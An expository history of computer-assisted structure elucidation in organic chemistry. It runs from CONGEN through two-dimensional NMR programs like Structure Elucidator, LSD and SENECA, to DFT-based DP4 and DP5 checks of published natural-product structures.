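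In X-ray crystallography, a chemist grows a crystal of the compound and aims X-rays at it. The molecules in a crystal are arranged regularly, so they scatter the rays into a pattern of spots. From the positions and brightness of the spots, a computer can calculate where the electrons are concentrated, and so where the atoms are. The skeleton-tracing NMR methods show which carbon atoms are bonded to each other, so the chemist can follow the skeleton from one carbon to the next. In a synthesis, the chemist builds the proposed structure from known compounds, using reactions whose results are well understood. If the product and the natural sample have the same spectra and other properties, they are very probably the same compound.

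All of these methods provide direct evidence for one particular structure, although they can go wrong. A crystallographer can mistake nitrogen for oxygen because the two scatter X-rays almost equally, and a reaction can take an unexpected course. Still, an X-ray analysis comes much closer to a sound checker than a mass spectrum does. Once a crystal has shown how the atoms are connected, the chemist doesn't need a list of the other possibilities, and it doesn't matter whether the structure was first proposed by a program, a colleague or a lucky guess.

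To accept a structure because CONGEN had excluded all the others, a chemist had to trust the molecular formula, every constraint and the program's code. A crystal structure was more direct evidence because it did not depend on how someone had interpreted a dozen NMR signals. CONGEN's guarantee was therefore most useful when direct methods were unavailable, for example because the compound would not crystallise or there was too little of it.

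Even then, CONGEN did not often reach the ideal of a single remaining structure, according to Lindsay and colleagues. When several were left, the chemist had to choose between them by judgement or by comparing predicted spectra. Gray was right that such a choice is not a proof, and his former colleagues had not treated the rankings for warburganal as one. His objection does not apply when only one structure is left, provided that all the constraints are true.

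Even without proving a structure, a list of several candidates could have helped a chemist decide what to measure next. Lindsay and colleagues imagined asking the program "what if" questions, such as how many candidates would remain if the molecule contained a certain fragment. The chemist could then test for whichever feature would shorten the list most. But the group did only preliminary work on the idea, and the programs gave users little help with it.

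## 1990 to 2009: two-dimensional NMR and false constraints

CONGEN and GENOA accepted as many constraints as a chemist could supply, but the spectra of the time did not provide enough of them for large molecules. Elyashberg and colleagues write that nobody produced a system for large, complex molecules in the first 20 years of CASE, and they attribute this mainly to the spectra. An ordinary NMR spectrum is one-dimensional, a single row of signals. A carbon's chemical shift often fits several kinds of surroundings, and the shifts don't show directly which carbons are neighbours.

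One way round this was to guess large pieces of the molecule from a library. Elyashberg and Williams (2021), in *ACD/Structure Elucidator*, describe the first version of Structure Elucidator, a program they helped develop for ACD/Labs. It looked for fragments whose known carbon signals matched the sample's and tried to join them. It solved 90% of 220 problems from textbooks and spectrum collections, but these molecules had at most 20 to 25 atoms besides hydrogen. The program failed when the library had no match for a fairly large part of the molecule. Natural products often have 25 to 100 atoms besides hydrogen, and a new one may well contain a piece that no library has.

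### Peaks that show which atoms are close

A two-dimensional NMR spectrum has chemical shifts along both axes. Each peak, called a correlation, shows that two nuclei, one with each shift, influence each other. In the three kinds of spectrum that CASE programs use most, this influence travels through the bonds between the nuclei and is usually hard to detect beyond three bonds.

| Spectrum | What a peak normally links | What a program concludes |
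|---|---|---|
| HSQC | A carbon and a hydrogen bonded to it | The two signals belong to the same position |
| COSY | Hydrogens on neighbouring carbons, three bonds apart | The two carbons share a bond |
| HMBC | A hydrogen and a carbon two or three bonds apart | The hydrogen's own carbon is one or two bonds from the other carbon |

In the alcohol CH₃–CH₂–CH(OH)–C(CH₃)₃, COSY links the hydrogens of the left-hand CH₃ to those of the CH₂, and the hydrogens of the CH₂ to the one on the CH carbon, so a program can join these three carbons in a row. The next carbon has no hydrogens, so COSY can't show its neighbours. HMBC spans this carbon with a peak between the hydrogens of the three methyls on the right and the CH carbon, which puts the CH carbon within two bonds of the methyl carbons.

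An HMBC peak is a vaguer constraint than a CONGEN fragment, because the hydrogen and carbon it links may be two or three bonds apart. But a molecule typically gives tens or hundreds of these correlations, all measured from the sample itself, so the program can build an unfamiliar skeleton without finding it in a library.

The distances in the table are assumptions. Some peaks, called nonstandard correlations, come from nuclei that are further apart than the program assumes, and no experiment reliably identifies them. Elyashberg and colleagues found at least one in about half of the molecules they studied. Some data sets had nearly 20, with distances one to three bonds longer than assumed.

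Individual peaks can still be very reliable. If each molecule had 80 independent correlations and 0.9% of them were nonstandard, about half of all molecules would have at least one nonstandard correlation. In practice, some molecules have many and others have none.

### Why only some false constraints are visible

Suppose the COSY spectrum of the alcohol above also had a nonstandard peak between the CH₃ on the left and the CH. The program would require a bond between these two carbons. The standard peak between the CH₃ and the CH₂ requires the CH₃ to bond to the CH₂ as well. But a carbon with three hydrogens can form only one more bond, so no structure can satisfy both constraints. The program can report the contradiction, and the user then knows that at least one constraint is false.

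Now suppose the genuine peak between the CH₃ and the CH₂ is missing, as expected peaks sometimes are. The program can then produce CH₃–CH(OH)–CH₂–C(CH₃)₃, an isomer that satisfies every COSY constraint, while the correct structure violates one. The answer looks normal, so the user has no reason to doubt it.

The HMBC peak from the three methyls would reveal the error, because their hydrogens are four bonds from the CH carbon in the wrong structure. A false constraint is therefore easiest to notice when many other constraints involve the same atoms. When there are few correlations, or only one of them is false, a wrong structure is more likely to satisfy all the constraints.

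### From spectra to a ranked list

Structure Elucidator's second version, which uses two-dimensional spectra, first draws a molecular connectivity diagram. The diagram shows each carbon with its hydrogens and chemical shift, the other atoms in the formula, and a line for every correlation. Where it can, the program works out from the shifts whether each carbon has a double or triple bond, and whether it must or must not have a neighbour such as oxygen or nitrogen. The user can edit these properties, but a mistake in them excludes the right structure, just as a false constraint did in CONGEN.

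The program then checks whether the correlations could all have their standard lengths. If not, it lengthens the suspicious ones by one bond. Next it joins the atoms in every way that fits the diagram. Because each carbon already has a measured shift, the program can filter the structures as it builds them, discarding those in which a chemical group's shift falls outside its usual range. According to Elyashberg and colleagues, even the most lenient filter makes the list of structures tens or hundreds of times shorter.

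Finally the program predicts the carbon spectrum of each remaining candidate and ranks the candidates by the average difference between predicted and measured shifts. The same structure can appear several times with its signals assigned to different atoms, so the program keeps only the version that fits best. By 2009 its two fast prediction methods had an average error of 1.8 ppm and could calculate 6,000 to 10,000 shifts a second. A slower method rechecks the top 20 to 50 candidates by looking up atoms with similar surroundings in 175,000 known structures.

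Faster predictions also made the results more reliable. When predictions were slow, users needed strict constraints to keep the list of candidates short. Once the program could rank hundreds of thousands of candidates in five to ten minutes, users could leave out the riskier constraints.

Elyashberg and colleagues tried the program on published spectra of hopeanolin, a compound from the bark of the tree *Hopea exalata*. They entered 80 HMBC and 3 COSY correlations. The program assigned bond types to all but ten of the carbons, and the user added one constraint, that three carbons with shifts between 170 and 180 ppm each had two oxygen neighbours. The check found no nonstandard correlations. The program generated 68 structures in 12 seconds. Nine passed the filters, and the published structure ranked first.

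### Generating structures from doubtful data

Cleospinol A, C₂₀H₃₂O₂, was a much harder test. Its spectra gave 21 COSY and 55 HMBC correlations, and 15 of these were nonstandard, including 12 of the 21 from COSY. The check detected contradictions and estimated that at least seven correlations were nonstandard. The program lengthened the suspicious ones by one bond but then generated no structures. Some nonstandard correlations had either been missed by the check or needed lengthening by more than one bond.

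For such cases the developers had devised fuzzy structure generation. The user sets the maximum number of nonstandard correlations. The program picks a set of suspect correlations, either allows them to span more bonds or ignores them, and generates every structure that fits the remaining data. It repeats this with other sets and merges the results. Elyashberg and Williams found that ignoring the suspect correlations was often better, because the user then doesn't have to guess how many extra bonds they span.

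The number of sets grows quickly. There are N!/(m!(N − m)!) ways to choose m suspects from N correlations, so choosing 5 from 60 gives about 5.5 million sets. The program uses the contradictions to reduce this number. If a group of correlations cannot all be standard, at least one of them must be a suspect, so the program can skip any set that includes none of them.

For cleospinol A, the developers allowed up to 15 nonstandard correlations. The program worked through 18,281,379 combinations, about one in 2,200 of those that Elyashberg and colleagues counted as possible. In 29 minutes it generated 769 structures, of which 430 passed the filters and 245 remained after it removed duplicates. The correct structure ranked first by every prediction method.

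With strict generation, the list is certain to include the right structure only if every correlation is standard. Fuzzy generation relaxes that condition. Here the right structure was certain to be on the list if no more than 15 correlations were nonstandard and the formula and other constraints were true. As a result, the list was longer, and picking out the right structure depended more on the predicted shifts.

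Fifteen was also the exact number of nonstandard correlations in the data, which the developers could count because other chemists had already published the structure. With an unknown compound, a user would have to guess the limit or raise it step by step, and a limit that is too low can again exclude the right structure.

### How often the safeguards fail

The filters rely on tables of the shifts and other spectral features that each chemical group normally produces. When the developers checked 280,000 known structures against these tables, 98% passed, so the filters would have rejected about 5,600 genuine structures. They may reject new compounds more often, because the developers built one of the tables from their own collection of known compounds and took the test structures from the program's library.

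The consistency check detects nonstandard correlations in about 90% of the data sets that contain them. Elyashberg and Williams report that it missed them in 6 of 50 natural products. Five of those 6 had only one nonstandard HMBC correlation, as one would expect if a lone error seldom contradicts anything. The developers had created the fuzzy method while solving these same 50 problems. In a new set of about 100 problems, the check missed nonstandard correlations in 13, and users solved those by raising the number of nonstandard correlations allowed, one at a time.

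A data set can pass the check and still contain a nonstandard correlation. Suppose that half of all data sets contain one, and that the check detects 90% of these and never raises a false alarm. Of 100 data sets, 55 would then pass, and 5 of those (about 9%) would contain a nonstandard correlation.

Later stages can still reveal the problem. Elyashberg and colleagues describe three warning signs:

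- If the list is empty, the constraints contradict one another.
- If the best candidate's predicted shifts are off by more than 3 to 4 ppm on average, about twice the usual error, the right structure may be missing.
- If the top two candidates are within 0.2 ppm of each other, the prediction cannot separate them, and a chemist has to decide.

Together, the check and such indirect signs caught 95% of the data sets with nonstandard correlations. The rest gave no warning.

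Boletunone B, a natural product whose first published structure was wrong, shows how easy a warning can be to miss. When the developers assumed that all its correlations were standard, the program returned 31 candidates in 12 seconds, but neither the right structure nor the one first published was among them. The only sign of a problem was that the best candidate was off by 3.1 ppm, barely inside the warning range. Under the developers' earlier threshold of 5.5 ppm, the list would have looked acceptable. When they allowed one nonstandard HMBC correlation, the program returned 135 candidates and ranked the right structure first.

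The predicted shifts could reveal this error because they do not depend on the correlations. They are less likely to reveal a mistake about a carbon's bond type, because the program also infers bond types from shifts. The table that assigns bond types and the shift predictions both rely on experience with known compounds, so both may be wrong for a carbon with very unusual surroundings.

All these figures come from the program's developers. The 2009 article states that its authors were employees, former employees or collaborators of ACD/Labs, which sells Structure Elucidator. Most of the tests also used published spectra of compounds with known structures, although in several tests the developers made sure that the structures were not in the program's database.

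*Blind trials of computer-assisted structure elucidation software* (Moser, Elyashberg and colleagues, 2012) reports a more demanding test by the company, using 112 data sets that outside scientists submitted between 2003 and 2011 without revealing the structures. In 100 cases the submitter either agreed with the program's answer or never confirmed it. In the other 12, the program's answer differed from the submitter's or the data were too poor to use. About 9% of the problems needed no structure generation, because a search of known compounds supplied the answer. In two cases the right structure ranked only 28th and 80th, among candidates with very similar scores. The trials were better evidence than tests on known compounds, but the company still classified the results.

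### Molecules with too few hydrogens

COSY and HMBC peaks all involve hydrogens, so a molecule with few hydrogens gives few constraints. The number of hydrogens can matter more than the molecule's size. Junker (2011), in *Statistical filtering for NMR based structure generation*, gives examples from COCON, a program that lists every structure compatible with a set of correlations. With the atom types fixed, COCON found one structure for ascomycin, which has 43 carbons, 68 for aflatoxin B1, which has 17 carbons, and 1,904 for the hydrogen-poor compound oroidin. Without fixed atom types, it found 523,668 for oroidin.

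The molecules whose structures Structure Elucidator could not determine were of this kind. Elyashberg and Williams name three alkaloids from the cryptolepine family in which about half of the skeleton has no hydrogens. The program was still building them from single atoms after 48 hours. Library fragments did not help either, because the library lacked suitable ones or there were too many ways to assign the measured signals to a fragment's atoms, sometimes more than 100 million.

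The developers eventually solved all three by assuming that the compounds belonged to the same family as other alkaloids from the same plant. They cut the published structures of eight relatives into 342 fragments and gave these to the program. The program then took ten seconds to list 13 candidates for one of the three, cryptolepicarboline, with the right one first. The developers had made the kind of assumption about a compound's source that Lindsay and colleagues had warned about.

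Chemists recorded the spectra of a fourth alkaloid, quindolinocryptotackieine, in 1991 but could not find a structure that fitted them. About a decade later, a spectroscopist spent roughly 48 hours with the program resolving ambiguous correlations one by one. The program then generated 266 structures in ten seconds. The correct structure ranked second by predicted shifts, and the chemists identified it using the mass spectrum and a further NMR measurement. Elyashberg and colleagues believe this was the first time an expert system had helped determine a complex natural product's structure after competent spectroscopists had failed.

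Better software has not removed the difficulty. *Challenging Structure Elucidation of Lumnitzeralactone, an Ellagic Acid Derivative* describes a more recent run of Structure Elucidator on a compound from a mangrove tree. The run took more than 18 hours and produced 44 proposals. Eight of these were the structure the chemists had already proposed, with some signals assigned to different atoms.

### How other programs handle false correlations

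Elyashberg and colleagues wrote in 2009 that Structure Elucidator was the only system with algorithms for finding and removing contradictions. LSD, a free program first published in 1991, later gained a similar ability. *Recent advances in the structure elucidation of small organic molecules* lists the automatic detection of very long-range correlations among LSD's improvements.

LSD builds a molecule by working through the correlations in turn. Nuzillard and Plainchont (2018), in *Tutorial for the structure elucidation of small molecules*, explain that the program first treats an HMBC peak as a two-bond correlation, then as a three-bond one, and finally, if the user permits, ignores it. The user sets how many peaks the program may ignore and how many bonds those peaks may span. In older versions, users had to find and delete such peaks by hand.

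Nuzillard and Plainchont advise leaving out weak peaks at first and letting the program ignore one correlation if it finds no structure. This advice relies on the fact that a nonstandard correlation usually leads to an empty list. But a user who drops a correlation only when the list is empty will miss cases like boletunone B, where the false constraint left many wrong candidates. A companion program, pyLSD, can rank the candidates by predicted chemical shifts, though it did not rank the right structure first for azadirachtin, a complex molecule.

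Junker's account of COCON describes no special treatment of nonstandard correlations. Junker concentrates on the opposite problem, too many candidate structures, and adds a filter that removes candidates containing arrangements of atoms that almost never occur in existing compounds. The software behind this filter failed on about 0.4% of nearly 13 million known compounds, or some 53,000 molecules. The filter kept the correct structure in all three of Junker's examples, but it could remove a correct structure that is unusual.

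Even a perfect set of correlations may not identify a single structure. In *Sampling CASE Application for the Quality Control of Published Natural Product Structures*, Moreira and Junker (2021) calculated the correlations that ten published structures should produce and entered them into COCON. The data had no false or missing peaks, yet for nine of the ten the program found between 2 and 25 structures that fitted.

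SENECA, developed by the chemist Christoph Steinbeck, searches for high-scoring structures instead of generating a complete list of candidates. *Evolutionary Algorithm as an Approach for Computer Assisted Structure Elucidation* (Han, 2003) describes a version that starts with a population of candidate structures, changes some of their bonds at random, swaps pieces between them and keeps those with the best scores. Each kind of evidence adds to a candidate's score. A candidate gets full points for an HMBC peak if the two correlated atoms are two or three bonds apart, and fewer if they are four apart. A nonstandard correlation therefore lowers the correct structure's score but doesn't exclude it.

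A random search like SENECA's can miss the right structure even if all the data are correct. In one of Han's tests, on the natural product polycarpol, SENECA examined 6,400 structures and found six that fitted the data. Han knew there were no others only because LUCY, a program that searches exhaustively, had found the same six.

*Building blocks for automated elucidation of metabolites* reports a larger test, on 41 compounds with limited spectral data. SENECA found the right structure at least once for 36 of them and ranked it first for 17. But only 1,096 of 4,100 single runs found the right structure when the score used NMR data alone, and 1,470 did when it also favoured structures that resembled known natural products. The search may never have reached a missing structure, so a chemist cannot rule out a structure just because SENECA did not list it.

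## 2005 to 2022: wrong published structures and checks by calculated spectra

Chemists had ignored the early CASE programs partly because they believed that chemists rarely overlooked the right structure. In their 2005 review *Chasing Molecules That Were Never There*, K. C. Nicolaou and Scott Snyder discussed natural products for which chemists had published the wrong structure. Since 1990 chemists had published hundreds of corrections to the structures of natural products. Errors kept appearing after the review. In *The role of computer-assisted structure elucidation (CASE) programs in the structure elucidation*, Burns, Mazzola and Reynolds (2019) still call the number of incorrect structures in the literature "disturbing".

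### How errors come to light

Some wrong structures have the right atoms connected in the wrong way, and a few have the wrong molecular formula. Others have the right connections but the wrong stereochemistry, which is the arrangement of the atoms in space. X-ray crystallography would settle most of these cases, but many families of natural products do not form suitable crystals. In *A Minimalist NMR Approach for the Structural Revision of Mucoxin*, Yan, Garzan and colleagues call total synthesis (building the whole molecule in the laboratory) the gold standard of proof for those families, and say that it reveals most errors.

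The toxin azaspiracid shows how much work this can take. Chemists at Tohoku University proposed a structure in 1998. According to Bluffton University's *Structure determination by synthesis*, Nicolaou's group made that structure and found it was not the toxin. The Tohoku chemists had been unsure about parts of the molecule and had suggested another version, so Nicolaou's group tried that too, but it was also wrong. After more laboratory and library work, the group settled on two further possibilities that differed in stereochemistry and made each in 96 steps.

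A synthesis tests only one candidate at a time, and a mismatch doesn't show which part of the candidate to change. Synthesis is also expensive, so chemists mostly reserve it for compounds they have another reason to make, such as possible drugs. If nobody wants to make a compound, an error in its published structure can stay in the literature indefinitely. The number of published corrections is therefore a minimum for the number of wrong structures, and nobody can work out from it what share of all published structures is wrong.

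### Hexacyclinol

In 2002, Udo Gräfe's group reported that hexacyclinol, a compound from the fungus *Panus rudis*, slowed the growth of cancer cells. The group proposed that it was an endoperoxide, a molecule with a ring containing two oxygen atoms bonded to each other.

In February 2006 *Angewandte Chemie* published a synthesis of this structure by James La Clair, who reported that the product's NMR spectrum matched the natural compound's. Such a match is usually accepted as proof of a structure, but some chemists found the report odd. Retraction Watch's *Chemistry journal and author retract paper dogged by questions since its publication* (2012) quotes the chemist and blogger Derek Lowe, who was surprised that a synthesis of more than 30 steps had a single author and had produced over three grams of the last intermediate. A footnote also stated that the operator who recorded the spectra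 had added the solvent's peak to one of them, in the wrong place.

That June, Rychnovsky (2006), in *Predicting NMR Spectra by Computational Methods*, questioned the structure itself. He used quantum mechanics to calculate the carbon chemical shifts of Gräfe's structure and found that they did not fit the measured spectrum. He proposed a diepoxide instead, a molecule with two rings that each contain one oxygen and two carbons, and its calculated shifts did fit. To show that the method could be trusted on such molecules, he also applied it to three other oxygen-rich natural products, and the calculated shifts agreed very well with the measured ones.

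No program had listed the diepoxide as a candidate. Rychnovsky reached it from panepophenanthrin, a compound found in another strain of the same fungus. He suggested that this compound could rearrange into hexacyclinol in the presence of acid and methanol. He had a good way to check a structure but no complete list of candidates, so the calculation alone could not exclude a third structure that fitted equally well.

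Later in 2006 a team led by John Porco, with Rychnovsky as a co-author, confirmed his revised structure with another synthesis. They made the diepoxide, and its hydrogen and carbon spectra matched those of the natural compound. Kocienski and Snaddon (2007), in *Synthesis of (+)-Hexacyclinol*, conclude that this work substantiates the revised structure. Rychnovsky had published his prediction before the result was known, so the match is more convincing than an explanation found afterwards would have been.

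La Clair suggested that the two structures might have similar hydrogen spectra because they are isomers. In 2009 Giacomo Saielli and Alessandro Bagno calculated both spectra for each structure and found that they should differ significantly, so a sample whose spectrum matched hexacyclinol's was very unlikely to be the endoperoxide. Some chemists accused La Clair of careless work or of fabricating data. The journal retracted the article in 2012, explaining that missing procedures and spectra prevented anyone from validating the synthesis. Its notice made no finding of carelessness or fabrication.

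For six years, the literature contained a synthesis that seemed to confirm a wrong structure. A synthesis is a strong check when it is carried out and reported properly, but readers usually have only the report. Rychnovsky's calculation needed only the proposed structure and the published spectrum, so any chemist with the software could repeat it.

### Rechecking published structures by program

Chemists can also give published data to a CASE program to see whether it finds a better structure than the published one. *Structural revisions of natural products by Computer-Assisted Structure Elucidation (CASE) systems* reviews such cases through 2009 and argues that a program lets researchers avoid wrong hypotheses and judge how reliable a suggested structure is.

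Boletunone B supports the second claim better than the first. Structure Elucidator's first list for the compound contained only wrong structures, so the program had not avoided wrong hypotheses. But the published structure wasn't on the list either, which was already a warning because it meant that this structure conflicted with at least one of the usual assumptions about the data.

A published structure that passes such a test may still be wrong. Moreira and Junker found that even perfect sets of correlations usually fit several structures, so choosing among them requires ranking them by chemical shift.

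Wolfgang Robien, an NMR specialist at the University of Vienna, applied this kind of check on a much larger scale. He used his software to examine about 700,000 carbon spectra, mostly from the published literature, and found a significant number of wrong structures and wrongly assigned signals. A structure generator then proposed reasonable alternatives, many of which fully agreed with corrections that chemists had already published. Robien concluded that software should be part of every step of structure elucidation, including the review of manuscripts.

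The agreement with known corrections is good evidence that the software finds real errors, but weaker evidence of how many of its warnings are false. At this scale, even a low rate of false warnings matters. Suppose that 1% of the 700,000 structures were wrong, and that a check flagged 90% of those and 2% of the correct ones. It would flag 6,300 wrong structures and 13,860 correct ones, so fewer than a third of its warnings would be justified. A journal could reasonably ask authors for more evidence after such a warning, but the warning alone would be a poor basis for rejecting their work.

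Wrong structures also make the checks less reliable. When an incorrect structure enters a reference collection, programs treat its chemical shifts as an example of what such a structure produces. Chemists may then use the collection to support a similar mistake, and each mistake added to the collection gives the error more statistical support.

### Calculating a spectrum from physics

Quantum-chemical calculation avoids most of this problem because it does not look up similar atoms in known compounds. In an NMR instrument, electrons circulating around a nucleus slightly weaken the magnetic field there. This effect, called shielding, depends on how the electrons are distributed, which quantum mechanics can predict from the types and positions of the atoms. Chemists usually calculate shielding with density functional theory (DFT), which approximates the behaviour of all the electrons from their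 overall density. Subtracting a nucleus's calculated shielding from that of a reference compound, tetramethylsilane, gives the nucleus's chemical shift.

Ermanis, Parkes and colleagues (2017), in *Doubling the Power of DP4 for Computational Structure Elucidation*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Search for the shapes, called conformers, that the molecule can take by rotating around its bonds. A simple mechanical model of the molecule is accurate enough for this step.
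2. Calculate the shifts of each low-energy conformer with DFT, sometimes after using DFT to refine its shape.
3. Average the shifts, giving more weight to conformers with lower energy because more of the molecules will have that shape.

At room temperature, a conformer whose energy is 1 kilocalorie per mole higher than another's is about 18% as common. If a carbon's shift is 30 ppm in the more common conformer and 35 ppm in the other, the weighted average is 30.8 ppm. If the calculation swaps the two energies, it gives 34.2 ppm. Ermanis and colleagues found larger errors for several groups of drug-like compounds, and one of their explanations is that some of these molecules are very flexible.

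DFT calculations also have systematic errors. With one common version, the errors cluster around 2 ppm for carbons with only single bonds and around −3 ppm for carbons with double bonds. A correction can remove much of this error. Ermanis and colleagues tested twelve versions of the calculation, and the average error ranged from 1.57 to 2.49 ppm for carbon and from 0.13 to 0.18 ppm for hydrogen.

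These errors are not much smaller than those of older methods. Structure Elucidator's fast predictions, based on known compounds, were off by 1.8 ppm on average, though on different molecules. The main advantage of DFT is that its errors have different causes. A table of known compounds is least reliable for a carbon whose surroundings appear in no known compound, which is also where a chemist is likely to make a mistake. DFT can treat such a carbon like any other. It also works from the molecule's three-dimensional shape, so it can distinguish stereoisomers.

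The independence has limits. Calculations take so long that chemists can run them on only a few candidates, which the generator's constraints and faster predictions select. If a table has already excluded the right structure, chemists never test it with DFT. Converting errors into probabilities also requires knowing how large the errors usually are, which chemists can learn only from compounds whose structures are known.

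### DP4: sharing probability among listed candidates

In 2010 Steven Smith and Jonathan Goodman, at the University of Cambridge, introduced DP4, a measure that turns differences in error between candidate structures into probabilities. If one candidate has an average error of 1.6 ppm and another 2.1 ppm, a chemist can't tell from those averages alone how confident to be in the first. Smith and Goodman tested DP4 on 21 natural products. According to ChemistryViews, chemists had originally got the structures wrong or had needed to synthesize many stereoisomers to establish them.

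DP4 first fits a straight line between each candidate's calculated shifts and the measured ones, and uses it to correct the calculated shifts. Let e(i,k) be the remaining error for nucleus k in candidate i, and let p(e) be the probability of an error as large as e when the structure is right. The likelihood of candidate i is the product over all n nuclei,

L(i) = p(e(i,1)) × p(e(i,2)) × … × p(e(i,n)),

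and its DP4 probability is its share of the total for all the candidates,

P(i) = L(i) / [L(1) + L(2) + … + L(m)],

where m is the number of candidates.

Small differences in p compound when the values are multiplied. If p is 0.3 for every carbon in one candidate and 0.2 for every carbon in another, a single carbon makes the first only 1.5 times as likely as the second. With 20 carbons it is about 3,300 times as likely, and DP4 gives it a probability of 99.97%. This calculation treats the 20 errors as independent. A mistake about the molecule's shape can cause errors at many carbons at once, so the real evidence may be much weaker. If the 20 carbons were worth only five independent ones as evidence, the probability would be 88%.

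The choice of p also matters because large errors are more common than the normal distribution implies. For an error at least four times the distribution's standard width, the normal distribution gives a probability of about 1 in 16,000. A t-distribution has thicker tails, whose thickness depends on its number of degrees of freedom. With 11 degrees of freedom, it gives about 1 in 480. A large error at one carbon can therefore ruin the right candidate's score if p is the normal distribution. The Goodman Group (2010) recommends the t-distribution on its website because it overstates the probability less often.

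Ermanis and colleagues measured this overconfidence by comparing DP4's average confidence in its first choice with how often that choice was right. Ideally, the two would be equal. On 42 natural products and drugs, some with as many as 32 possible stereoisomers, a better DFT method and a better error distribution reduced the overconfidence sevenfold. More elaborate error distributions did even better on the compounds used to construct them, but lost much of that advantage on compounds that had been left out.

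Better statistics cannot remove DP4's main weakness. The probabilities always add up to one, even if every candidate is wrong. Suppose a chemist lists two poor candidates with likelihoods of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹¹. DP4 gives the first

10⁻⁸ / (10⁻⁸ + 10⁻¹¹) = 99.9%.

If the chemist then thinks of a third structure with a likelihood of 10⁻⁴, the first candidate's probability drops to 0.01%, although its match with the spectrum has not changed. Nobody could tell from the first result alone that a structure ten thousand times as likely was missing.

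This makes DP4 well suited to use with a complete generator. Chemists often know how the atoms are connected and need only the stereochemistry. They can then list every possible arrangement, since there are rarely more than a few dozen, so DP4's assumption holds. A CASE program can likewise list every possible set of connections if its constraints are true. If a false constraint has excluded the right structure, DP4 will still rank a wrong one first, possibly with a probability close to 100%.

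### DP5: judging one candidate by itself

In *The DP5 probability, quantification and visualisation of structural uncertainty in single molecules*, Howarth and Goodman (2022) set out to estimate how likely a single candidate structure is to be correct, without assuming that the correct structure is on any list of candidates. Their program needs one structure and one carbon spectrum.

DP5 begins with the same DFT calculation as DP4, but then compares the error for each carbon in the candidate with 63,542 known errors from 5,140 molecules. It gives more weight to errors from carbons with similar surroundings, because an error of 4 ppm may be normal for one kind of carbon and very unusual for another.

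The program combines the carbons' probabilities into a score for the whole molecule. If it only multiplied them, one carbon with a poor fit would decide the result, so the formula includes a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers. If 19 carbons have a probability of 0.5 and one has 0.001, the geometric mean is 0.37, compared with 0.5 if all twenty had 0.5. This averaging protects a right structure from one bad prediction, but it can also hide a mistake that affects only one or two carbons. To partly make up for this, the program shows each carbon's probability on a drawing of the molecule, so that a chemist can see which region looks doubtful. Heuristic DENDRAL could not do this, because a peak in a mass spectrum may come from many parts of a molecule.

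The last step converts the score into a probability. Howarth and Goodman paired spectra with wrong molecules that had the same number of carbons, and compared the scores of right and wrong pairs. They weighted the wrong pairs so that the average errors in these pairs were as small as those in the right ones. Even then, right structures most often received the highest possible probability, and many wrong structures received a probability close to zero.

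The highest possible probability is 72%, because DFT is inaccurate enough that a wrong structure can sometimes fit a carbon spectrum as well as the right one. Evidence beyond the carbon spectrum alone can raise the figure. If a structure is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, a result of 72% means that the score is about 2.6 times as common among right structures as among wrong ones. A chemist who was already 90% sure for independent reasons would then be about 96% sure, while one who started at 10% would reach only 22%.

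Howarth and Goodman then tried DP5 on thirteen published structures that chemists had later corrected. In twelve cases, the wrong structure scored at or close to zero. In nine of those, the corrected structure scored clearly higher, but in the other three it also scored low. In the thirteenth case, the wrong structure scored higher than the corrected one. A referee who used DP5 to question low-scoring structures would have caught twelve of the thirteen errors, but would also have questioned at least three correct structures. These molecules were unusually difficult, so the rate of false alarms should be lower for ordinary ones.

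In one of the three double rejections, the chemists who first interpreted the spectrum had missed a peak. Without it, DP4 gave the wrong structure a probability of 100%, while DP5 gave both structures very low probabilities. When Howarth and Goodman restored the peak, DP5 gave the right structure 21.6% and the wrong one 0%. The low DP5 probabilities had correctly indicated a problem, which lay in the chemists' reading of the spectrum as well as in the structure.

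The failure in the thirteenth case has two possible explanations. Howarth and Goodman suspect the bromine atoms in the correct structure, which make DFT less accurate. Kotlyarov, Howarth and Goodman (2026) point out in *DP5 without DFT* that the wrong structure should give 11 carbon signals and the correct one 13, and that weak signals may have been lost in the noise. The two structures also have very different masses, so a mass spectrum could have distinguished them even if the carbon spectrum was poor.

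When the right structure is on the list, DP4 has a slight advantage. On the 42 compounds that Ermanis and colleagues had used, with carbon spectra only, DP4 picked the right stereoisomer for 19 and DP5 for 16. Stereoisomers often differ by only 1 to 2 ppm on average, about as much as the DFT error, and DP5 tends to give them all similar probabilities. Both methods did better than chance, but each was wrong for more than half of the compounds.

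Howarth and Goodman recommend using DP4 and DP5 together. For five of the 42 compounds, every stereoisomer had a low DP5 probability. This suggests that the right structure is missing from the candidates, that the signals are wrongly assigned or that the sample is impure. In each case, DP4's choice is less reliable. A result like this gives the chemist a reason to look for more candidates, although DP5 does not supply them.

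### From distrust to recommendation

In 1987 Neil Gray argued that chemists rarely had problems for which the programs were useful. By 2019 Burns and colleagues were recommending CASE to chemists who study natural products. They think CASE reduces the risk of publishing a wrong structure because it generates every structure consistent with the data and ranks them by probability. They also think it can determine the structures of complex natural products, except possibly those with very few hydrogens.

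Since Gray wrote, two-dimensional NMR had begun to supply enough constraints for large molecules, and programs had come to rely less heavily on the user's own interpretation. Published corrections of hundreds of mistakes had also weakened the argument that experts did not need help. For a chemist who had read them, it was harder to dismiss a list of 42 alternatives as a theoretical worry than it had been in 1982.

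Burns and colleagues recommend the programs with reservations. They discuss the problems that nonstandard correlations cause and compare how four programs handle them. These four also do not determine the stereochemistry, so a chemist needs other methods, such as DFT, to complete the structure.

They also suggest a challge match between the developers of the programs. This would fill a gap in the evidence, since most performance figures come from developers testing their own programs on problems they chose. Every program would receive the same spectra, and someone outside the companies would decide which answers were right. The most informative problems would be new compounds with false correlations or few hydrogens, whose structures the organisers knew from X-ray analysis but had not published.

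A vendor's record is a weaker substitute. ACD/Labs, which sells Structure Elucidator, has claimed 82 successes in 82 challenges. Even if these were a random sample of real problems, a program that failed 3.6% of the time would have about a 5% chance of solving all 82. They are unlikely to be a random sample, because people choose which problems to submit. The company also decides what counts as a success. Its earlier blind trials included disagreements and data too poor to use, and the success rate depends heavily on whether such cases are counted as failures or left out.

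Vendors have also adopted methods from academic research. In a 2021 conference poster, ACD/Labs reports that DP4 can help choose between candidates in CASE even when the shifts come from empirical predictions instead of DFT. Using empirical predictions makes DP4 fast enough for long lists of candidates, but the final ranking then relies on known compounds, as the earlier filters do, and loses the independence that DFT provided. The poster also compares different measures, including whether each one requires the correct structure to be in the set.

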